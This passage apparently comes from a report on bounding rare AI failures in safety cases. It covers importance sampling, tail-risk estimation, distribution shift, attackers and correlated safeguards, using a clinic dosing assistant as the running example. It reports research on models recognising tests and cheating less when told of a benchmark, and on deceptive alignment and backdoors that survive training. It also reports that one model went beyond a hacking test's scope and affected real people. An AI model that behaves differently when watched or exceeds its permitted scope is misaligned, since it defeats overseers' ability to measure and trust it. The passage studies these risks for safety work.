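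Counting only passes and failures discards information that could help estimate such small probabilities. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Most of the requests it had seemed to handle safely therefore had a small but measurable probability of failure. Researchers have tried to use such information by steering tests towards failures, by analysing the numbers inside the model, and by extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure.

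### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution that makes failures common, then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in actual use, and q(x) its probability in the test distribution, which statisticians call the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. After n draws from q, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × [F(x1) × p(x1)/q(x1) + ... + F(xn) × p(xn)/q(xn)].

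Suppose 1 order in 10,000 comes with a record that lists two current doses, and the assistant misreads a tenth of these records and no others. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, so a random sample of 1,000 orders would very probably contain no failures. The team instead draws half of its 1,000 test orders from the two-dose records and half from the rest. The 500 two-dose records produce about 50 failures. Two-dose records are 5,000 times as common in the test as in actual use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50/5,000 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

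Researchers can calculate the weights exactly for a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its successive word fragments. They usually study the answers to one fixed prompt. To make harmful answers more likely, Angell and colleagues build their proposal by adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

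Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training, to produce the proposal. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-weight version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were simple, such as a particular word fragment appearing anywhere in the output, because their true probabilities can be calculated independently. For such events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used to train the proposal.

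A related technique, multilevel splitting, writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a run must pass six stages to fail, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage pass it, the probability of failure is one in a million, but each stage's pass rate is easy to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and periodically shift sampling effort towards the partly written answers that look most likely to end in failure.

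### Estimating a failure that nobody can produce

Importance sampling works only if some failures can be found. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a research programme for cases where none can. It focuses mainly on deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful goals behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave, but perhaps too rarely for testers to see it. An estimate based on the model's internal structure might still show that it is more likely to behave catastrophically than a harmless model.

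Suppose a catastrophe requires twenty internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all twenty are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But this calculation assumes independence, which the union bound does not require. If the twenty features are always active together, the probability is 1%.

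The Alignment Research Center acknowledges a version of this problem in its proposal, which approximates the distribution of activations one layer at a time. Imagine a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A layer-by-layer analysis that can't model the function treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. If a catastrophe required twenty different such checks to succeed, the same reasoning would put its probability at about one in a million, even though it was certain to happen.

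Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of Python code. The model failed if its top choice for the next word fragment was a particular target. Wu and Hilton chose targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times.

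| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | Favours input fragments that raise the target's score, treating each position separately | Better of the two importance sampling methods on smaller models |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | Changes one fragment at a time, favouring whole inputs that give the target a high score | Better of the two on larger models |
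| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splits each sampled activation into two parts and recombines the parts of different samples as if they were independent | Worse than both importance sampling methods |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than always guessing the same number |

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the loss is larger for underestimates, the more dangerous error. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and several methods often gave zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice.

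Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it needs no such adjustment. The importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets because they had found no input that produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations, was generally the most accurate when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when the score penalized underestimates severely. A tendency to overestimate is useful in a safety case, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough.

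Some probabilities are infeasible to estimate by sampling but easy to estimate from a model's structure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives that output a probability of about 2^-256. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a less artificial case. Its method estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It does this without running any inputs through the network, and in some cases is over 100 times more efficient than sampling. The advantage grows as events become rarer. But these networks are untrained, and the paper's theorem limits only the average error over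 many random networks, not the error for the particular network a developer wants to use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in one attempt. Among more prompts, the highest elicitation probability will usually be higher. Jones and colleagues found that it often grows in a regular way, approximately

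−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches, and C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test prompts.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the tenth-highest elicitation probability, Q(100), is 1 in 10,000 and the highest, Q(1,000), is 1 in 1,000. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. The developer can make this forecast even if no test answer was harmful.

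To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that a tested model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would give one specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

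Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a model gives at least one such answer when it answers up to 500,000 prompts once each. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was a factor of about 20. In all these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. An attacker who changes tactics after studying the model would violate this condition.

### Why an underestimate breaks the sum

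A sum of failure probabilities is an upper bound only if every term is. Two rows in the clinics' budget allow 3 misread records and 2 missed drug interactions per 100,000 orders, or 5 together. Suppose the team has a justified upper bound of 2 for the interactions but uses its importance sampling estimate of 1 for the misread records. The sum is 3, which is within the budget, but it is not an upper bound because the 1 is only an estimate.

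Now suppose the assistant has another weakness, unknown to the team. One order in 20,000 has a record giving the dose in an obsolete unit, and the assistant misreads all of these. The true rate of misread records is then 6 in 100,000. If missed interactions occur at their limit and never in the same order as a misread record, the true total is 8 in 100,000. The union bound's safety margin comes from overlap between events, so it doesn't help here, where there is none.

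Importance sampling would probably not reveal the mistake. Half of the 1,000 test orders come from outside the two-dose records, and the chance that at least one of these 500 has an obsolete unit is about 2.5%. The other 97.5% of the time, the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, about a sixth of the true rate. When such an order does turn up, its failure has a weight of about 2, because these orders are half as common in the test as in use, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in 100,000. The method is still unbiased, because its estimates average out to the true rate of 6 in 100,000 over many repetitions. If the team had tested only two-dose records, it would never have seen the obsolete-unit failure, however many samples it drew.

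The results also don't show that anything is wrong. The 50 or so failures all have the same weight, which statisticians usually take as a sign of a reliable estimate. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights in their own method "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They train the proposal to produce failures more often, which can concentrate it on the failures that are easiest to find and make the rest even less likely to appear.

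Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities for each word fragment, so their proposal can produce every answer the original model can. This makes the estimate right on average, but the weights can still be very large. With an equal mixture, each fragment can multiply an answer's weight by as much as 2. The weight of a hundred-fragment answer can therefore reach about 10^30, and one rare answer could outweigh all the others.

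The clinics could calculate a valid but loose upper bound from their 1,000 tests. With no failures outside the two-dose records, the zero-failure bound on the rate of such failures is 3 in 1,000 under the test distribution. Multiplying by the weight of 2 gives 6 in 1,000 in actual use, twice the bound from 1,000 randomly drawn orders with no failures. The concentrated test helps only if the team has separate evidence that the other orders are safe.

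Nazeri and colleagues prove lower bounds on the probability of rare failures in language models. Their algorithm searches for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds, so the total can't exceed the true probability. A lower bound can refute a safety case if it is above the tolerated probability, but it can't support one. To get an upper bound in the same way, the developer would have to find harmless answers that account for nearly all the probability, or 99.999% of it for a limit of 1 in 100,000.

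### When a good estimate is worth more than a weak bound

Researchers working on these methods can reply that a valid bound may be useless. One thousand clean tests show only that the failure rate is below about 300 in 100,000, whether the real rate is 200 or 0.01 in 100,000. An estimate within a factor of ten would distinguish these cases and help a developer decide which failures to fix first. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts while a model is in use, so that the developer can act before a failure occurs.

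The Alignment Research Center makes a more ambitious version of this argument. Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do it in every case. But an estimate only has to be good enough to reveal that a model sometimes deliberately causes a catastrophe. Training produced that behaviour with a limited amount of computation, so the Center hopes that a comparable amount could detect it. In 2024, the Center said that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

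This defence works best when the estimate is high, because a high estimate is a reason to investigate or delay release, and a false alarm usually does only modest harm. A low estimate could mean that the model is safe or that the method missed something, and the safety case has to rule out the second. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to use alongside other analysis, not as certified bounds.

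A developer could try to turn estimates into upper bounds by multiplying them by a margin based on past errors. When Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of events rarer than 10^-7 on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth, so multiplying by 16 would usually be enough. Multiplying Jones and colleagues' forecasts by ten would still leave up to 28% of them too low. Either margin is justified only if the new failure resembles the events used to measure the errors, and an AI agent deleting a company's database may not resemble a rare word appearing in a text.

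Checking directly how far off an estimate is takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% takes about 10^11 runs of the model, and the computation needed for such checks limited the size of the models they could study. The estimation methods already run on larger models. Jones and colleagues used a leading commercial model of its time, and Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability on modern large models. But a developer who gets an estimate of one in a billion for complex harmful behaviour in a large model has no practical way to measure its error by sampling.

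## Do the bounds still hold after deployment?

The clinics will find it harder to meet the requirement of a common distribution than the company with the million servers, which made all the random choices itself. A language model also makes random choices when it picks its words, but whether it fails depends mostly on what people give it to read. The clinics don't control which patients fall ill, what specialists write in their letters or who tries to trick the assistant. When any of this changes, an event bound that was correct when the team finished testing can become too low.

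### When the mix of inputs changes

If the team knows how far actual use differs from the test, it can correct the sum. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. By this definition, an event's probability in use is at most its probability in the test plus d. The union of the failure events is itself an event, so the team needs to add d only once:

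P_use(A1 or ... or Am) ≤ b1 + ... + bm + d.

A team that corrected its m event bounds one by one before adding them would add m × d and gain nothing from it.

The other standard correction multiplies the bound by a ratio. Suppose no input is more than w times as likely in use as in the test. The failure probability is a sum over inputs, and each input contributes its own probability times the chance that the system fails on it. No contribution can grow by more than a factor of w, so the sum can't either. With w = 100, a bound of one in a million becomes one in 10,000.

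In the earlier example, 1 order in 10,000 came with a record listing two current doses, and the assistant misread a tenth of these, or 1 order in 100,000. Suppose the clinics merge with a hospital and such records become ten times as common. Then w is 10, and the corrected limit of 10 in 100,000 is exactly the new failure rate. The distance d is 90 in 100,000, which gives a higher limit of 91 in 100,000, because this correction covers the case where the assistant misreads every additional record.

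The ratio correction fails when deployment includes cases that could not have appeared in the test. If 1 order in 1,000 is for a drug approved after the test, w is infinite and the correction gives no limit. The distance correction still gives a limit, but it adds 100 in 100,000, which is ten times the clinics' whole budget.

Developers rarely know either number. Long texts almost never repeat, so nobody can count how often each one occurs in the test and in use. The team can count categories instead, such as two-dose records, but then it has to assume that the failure rate within each category stays the same. Rare events also make d hard to estimate. A new kind of order that makes up 1 in 100,000 would use a tenth of the budget, and a comparison based on 10,000 recent orders would miss it about 90% of the time. The safety case also needs d or w for the coming year, but the team has only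 past data.

Checks on the running system can replace some of this missing knowledge. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose separate checks on an AI agent's plan, its surroundings and its actions, and use the union bound to put an upper limit on the chance that at least one layer fails. They point out that existing detectors of unusual inputs show that an input differs from the training data, but not whether the guarantee covers current conditions. They want the system to check this before it acts. For example, a conventional program in the clinics could send every order for an untested drug to a doctor, so the assistant would never handle the orders that made w infinite.

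The team can also keep measuring the failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical limits that stay valid however often someone looks at the results, though nobody has yet built these into a guarantee with several layers. This is slow when failures are rare. Suppose the rate of harmful orders rises from 3 to 30 in 100,000 and pharmacists check 200 of each day's 2,000 orders. They would find the first harmful order after about 17 days on average, and by then the assistant would have written about ten harmful orders.

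A monitor that blocks bad actions before they take effect avoids this delay. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a common arrangement in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Therefore, whenever the monitored model changes, a safety case that counts the monitor as a barrier needs a new bound on what the monitor misses.

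### When an attacker chooses the input

An average failure rate over inputs doesn't limit what happens on the one input an attacker picks. If the assistant obeys hidden instructions in only one wording out of a billion, random tests will show a failure rate near zero, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. An undetectable backdoor is the extreme case of this problem. Levy and Perl exclude attackers from their certificate for this reason. Their method treats failures as natural and random, as aviation standards do.

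The team can't practically cover attackers by applying the union bound to every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens.

A sum with that many terms can still be small. Suppose a company draws one random seed, which fixes 94 independent Miller–Rabin bases for every odd number below 10^50. Each odd composite passes all 94 of its rounds with probability at most 4^−94, or about 2.5 in 10^57. There are fewer than 10^50 such composites, so the sum of these probabilities is below one in a million. Even if the company then published the seed, there would almost certainly be no odd composite in that range that an attacker could pass off as prime.

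For a language model, the team has no theorem that gives such limits, so it would have to get them from tests. To show with 95% joint confidence that the failure probability is at most p on every prompt, it would need about 118/p failure-free trials per prompt instead of 3/p. That increase is manageable, but the team would have to run those trials on all 10^50 prompts.

If a system's output changes smoothly, a finite number of checks can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a learned calculator takes a patient's weight, from 40 to 140 kg, and gives a dose. Engineers have proved that the dose changes by at most 2 mg per kilogram, and they check the dose at all 101 whole-kilogram weights. Every possible weight is within half a kilogram of a checked one, so its dose is within 1 mg of a checked dose. If all 101 doses are at least 1 mg below the safe maximum, no weight in the range can produce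 an overdose, even if an attacker chooses it.

Mathematicians call the checked points a net. Because of the smoothness guarantee, an overdose at any weight would require a dose within 1 mg of the maximum at one of the 101 points. If the calculator also made random choices, the team could bound the probability of such a dose at each point and add the 101 bounds. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With the same spacing, five measurements need about 10^10 points and ten need about 10^20. Mathematicians still use nets in high dimensions when they can prove that the probability at each point shrinks faster than the number of points grows.

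Text lacks the smoothness that a net requires. "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character, but a correct assistant must treat them very differently, so a guarantee that small changes in spelling have small effects would rule out correct behaviour. A distance based on meaning would avoid this problem, but Bensalem and colleagues note that nobody has one suited to what language models handle. They write that existing methods can certify that a model withstands limited noise in its tokens, but not that it treats two texts with the same meaning alike.

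Current models often respond inconsistently to requests that mean the same thing. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in wording or format that preserved the meaning made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time.

The clinics could instead reduce what an attacker can choose. If a form with twenty yes-or-no boxes replaced the attached letters, there would be 1,048,576 ways to fill it in. With a fixed patient record and the assistant's randomness switched off, the team could run the assistant on every one. It would then need no assumption about how often each set of answers occurs or who fills in the form.

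### When the model can recognize a test

Test cases may also differ from real ones in ways that the testers overlook but the model detects. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. If the clinics test the assistant on invented patients, and it is more careful with records that look invented, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will perform with real patients.

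A model that recognizes tests reduces the number of trials that count, as does a grader who misses failures. If the assistant recognizes 90% of the tests, 100,000 clean orders support an upper limit on the failure rate of 30 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000. If it recognizes all of them, they support no limit. This calculation still assumes that the tests it fails to recognize are typical of real orders.

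There is now strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them at AISI, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use for *EvalDetectBench* and asked 12 models which were which. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each developer did best.

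These scores also give a minimum for d. If two distributions are at distance d, no method can separate them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2. A score of 0.76 therefore means d is at least 0.31, and a score of 0.89 means it is at least 0.53. For tests and uses like those in this collection, the distance correction would put the upper limit on the probability of failure above 50%, which is too high to be useful.

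That correction assumes the worst case, where every difference between tests and use leads to harm. A model may recognize a test and still behave as it would otherwise, and then no correction is needed. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked. They regard this as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

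Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test, at rates that vary widely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had models act as research assistants with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. In December 2026, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gave a rate of 96% for Claude Mythos 5.2 in one test before the model's release. These rates come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. But *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

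Counting such remarks can miss many cases in which a model notices it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that a simple measurement of each model's activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few explicit remarks in its tests and treats that count as a lower limit.

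The safety case depends on how much recognising a test changes behaviour, and there is less evidence on that. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, in which Anthropic's models were given a task on which they tended to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. An estimate based on the runs with that line would have understated the rate without it by a factor of almost five.

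Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The direction affects whether a bound from the test is too low or too high. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave badly in a test because it recognizes that its actions have no real consequences. A bound from that test would then be too high, which is the safer error.

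Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had intended and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The lower failure rate should largely carry over to deployment if it comes from training, but may not if it comes from test awareness.

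Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, similarly could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to test awareness (Fortune, 2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model at all because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

### Realistic tests, real data and checks inside the model

One reply is to make tests harder to recognize. Souly and colleagues studied how the coding tool Claude Code communicates with its model, copied its tools and instructions, and ran tasks based on their own institute's use of it. On these ordinary tasks, the best of the models they tested picked out the simulated transcript in 62% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Their sabotage scenarios remained recognizable. They explain that models may rarely meet such high-stakes tasks in real use, so the task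 itself can reveal that it is a test. The tests are therefore less realistic for the catastrophic failures that worry developers most than for everyday ones.

Even 62% is far from good enough for the distance correction. If that were the exact rate, d would be at least 0.13, more than a thousand times the clinics' budget. Realistic tests make it more plausible that behaviour carries over to deployment, but d is still too large to add to the sum.

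Developers can also build tests from real conversations by removing the last answer and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues studied this method and found that a model's judgment of whether the result was a test still depended on which company's model had written the original conversation, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family.

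A better option for the clinics is to run the assistant in parallel with the doctors before relying on it. The assistant drafts an order from every real record as it arrives, the doctors write the orders that patients receive, and pharmacists compare the two. The assistant's inputs are then the same as in real use, so they give it no way to distinguish the test from deployment. An AI agent that edits files or sends messages is harder to test this way because its actions affect its later inputs. Testers have to simulate the effects of those actions, and the agent may be able to recognize the simulation.

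Interpretability researchers look for test awareness inside the model. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), Anthropic used a tool that translates Claude's activations into text and detected suspicion of a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real sessions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic changed Sonnet 4.5's activations to steer it away from mentioning tests. This made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios staged to tempt it.

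These methods can reveal that clean tests are misleading, but they can't yet establish an event bound. A tool that detects no suspicion may be measuring the wrong signal. Heidari and colleagues found that the activations they measured barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. A steered model also differs from the model that people will use, and strong steering can damage its answers in other ways.

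### When the model is updated

A new version of the model is a new system, so trials of the old version did not test it. Bensalem and colleagues write that the structure of a safety argument can still hold after an update, but that developers must estimate its probabilities again from new runs. The list of failure events may therefore carry over to the new version.

Small version changes can matter. When peralice added the same line about a benchmark for Fable 5.1, the previous version, the rate of cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. A team could reasonably have concluded that telling the model about the test made little difference, which would have been wrong one version later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

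The clinics can avoid repeating all 5,000 hours of checking if they keep the 100,000 records from a clean test. They run the new version on the same records, and a computer compares its orders with the old ones. Any order that matches the one the pharmacists already approved for that record needs no further check. If 40 orders differ, the pharmacists can review them in two hours. If all 40 are harmless, the new version has 100,000 clean trials, and the limit is again 3 in 100,000.

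This shortcut requires that the new version's developers did not use the stored records, either in training or to correct mistakes the clinics had found by using them. Otherwise a clean result may only show that the model has learned these particular cases. Each reuse of the records also adds a chance of error. If the team wants 95% confidence that its limits for ten successive versions are all correct, it has to split the 5% chance of error among the ten limits, which raises each one to 5.3 in 100,000. The records also become outdated, since they represent the patients and letters of the year the clinics collected them, and a model might recognize from their dates that they are a test.

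Other changes can also invalidate a bound, such as new instructions to the model, a different temperature or a new release of the checking program. The team should therefore state which versions and settings each bound covers, and until when. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for a similar approach to frontier models, with staged release, live measurement and permission that developers must renew. The clinics could, for example, use a new version for 50 orders a day before using it for all 2,000. This would expose fewer patients to an unknown failure, but at that rate 100,000 trials would take more than five years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model long before then.

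## What happens when failures are many, repeated or share a cause?

Suppose the clinics meet their target of 1 harmful order in 10,000, and then grow until the assistant writes a million orders a year. Adding up the probabilities of harm for the year's orders gives 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100, which is useless as a limit on the probability of at least one harmful order because a probability can't exceed 1.

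The sum still limits the expected number of harmful orders. Each order adds its own probability of harm to that number, however the orders are related, so the clinics can expect at most 100 harmful orders a year. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a year with 1,000 or more harmful orders is therefore at most 100/1,000, or 10%. If such years were more likely, they alone would push the average above 100.

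The clinics may care most about the expected number of wrong doses, but for a catastrophe that can happen only once, a developer needs the probability that it happens at all. To keep the chance of even one failure in a million uses below 1%, the union bound requires a limit of 1 in 100 million per use. With random tests alone, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300 million trials without a failure, or 300 for every real use. The ratio is the same for a service of any size.

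### Harm per interaction and harm per year

The choice between these probabilities can affect how the law treats a system. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but leaves open which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) contrasts the event that one particular interaction causes harm with the event that at least one interaction causes harm during the year. The first is usually improbable, but the second is much more probable because the chances accumulate across users and over time.

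The Act lets companies assess some of their own systems, and a company that wants to avoid regulation could pick the event with the lower probability. Gil Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. They also discuss expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds the results. Expected risk remains informative over a million uses, but it can make an extremely severe harm look minor if the harm is unlikely enough.

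They use a forecast of a 40% chance of rain to illustrate the difference between events. If this is the chance of rain in any given minute, they conclude that rain at some point in the day is almost certain. That is true where showers come and go, but where it rains either all day or not at all, the chance of rain at some point is still 40%. To work out the probability for the day from the probability for each minute, we need to know how rain in one minute is related to rain in the others.

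The same is true of the clinics' orders. In each row of this table, an average of 1 order in 10,000 is harmful, and the expected number of harmful orders is 100 a year.

| How harmful orders arise | Chance of any in a year | Number in a year that has some |
|---|---|---|
| Each order fails independently | Almost 100% | About 100 |
| A faulty update spoils 10,000 orders in a row | About 1% | Usually 10,000 |
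| A fault affects all of a year's orders or none | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

The union bound gives 100 for all three. The true probability of at least one failure can be anywhere from the probability of the most likely single failure up to the sum, or up to 1 if the sum exceeds 1.

Adding up the error probabilities of the tokens in a language model's answer gives the average number of errors, but not the chance that the answer contains an error. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, answers of 5,000 tokens have 5 errors on average. Those errors may cluster in answers to hard questions. If 1 answer in 100 has errors in a tenth of its tokens and the rest have none, the error rate per token is still 1 in 1,000 and the average is still 5, yet 99% of answers are free of errors. People often argue that long outputs must go wrong because small errors compound, and calculate that a 5,000-token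 answer is free of errors with probability 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. That calculation is right only if the chance of an error stays at 1 in 1,000 for each new token after an error-free start.

The argument also assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer, but a model may write down a wrong intermediate result, then notice and correct it. A forecast of harm would have to assume that a listed failure leads to harm. This is the reverse of coverage, and a safety case doesn't require it. Long outputs may still be unreliable, but a developer has to measure whole outputs to find out how often they fail.

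### Safeguards that must all fail

The year's failures go under an OR gate because any one of them is enough to trigger it, and the union bound holds however they are related. Layers of protection against the same harm go under an AND gate, since all of them must fail for the harm to occur. Multiplying their failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently.

The Fréchet inequalities give the limits for an AND gate when nobody knows how the events are related:

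max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because A and B can't happen together more often than either one happens. If two programs check the assistant's orders and each misses 1% of the harmful ones, then 1 harmful order in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, and 1 in 100 does when they miss the same orders. Without evidence about how the misses are related, the safety case can justify only the 1 in 100 rate, which is the same as for one program alone.

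The gap between independent and shared failures grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, and 1 in 10 if they always fail in the same cases. If some condition defeats all ten and occurs only 1 time in 1,000, they fail together at least that often, which is ten million times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not bring the probability below 1 in 1,000.

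Dung and Mai then ask how far this applies to AI safety techniques. They check seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities, or a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their assessment, the five conditions that could defeat learning from human feedback could also defeat the other two. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalizes from its safety training in dangerous ways.

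Some pairs, such as AI debate and representation engineering, look more promising. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activations that correspond to concepts like honesty. In the comparison, dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice or that developers can combine it with current training methods.

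Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their comparison are judgments about whether a condition could defeat a technique. The entries don't measure how often it would, so the comparison can't supply the joint probability that an AND gate needs. But it gives developers reason to distrust a calculation that multiplies the failure rates of similar techniques. Dung and Mai also cite some direct evidence of shared failure, an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods, even together, could fail to remove a backdoor from a model.

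One recommendation is that researchers often favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if these fail more often. Suppose a first safeguard misses 1% of failures. Adding a second that misses the same 1% still leaves 1% missed, while adding one that misses 10%, independently of the first, reduces this to 0.1%.

### A flag that switched off two safeguards

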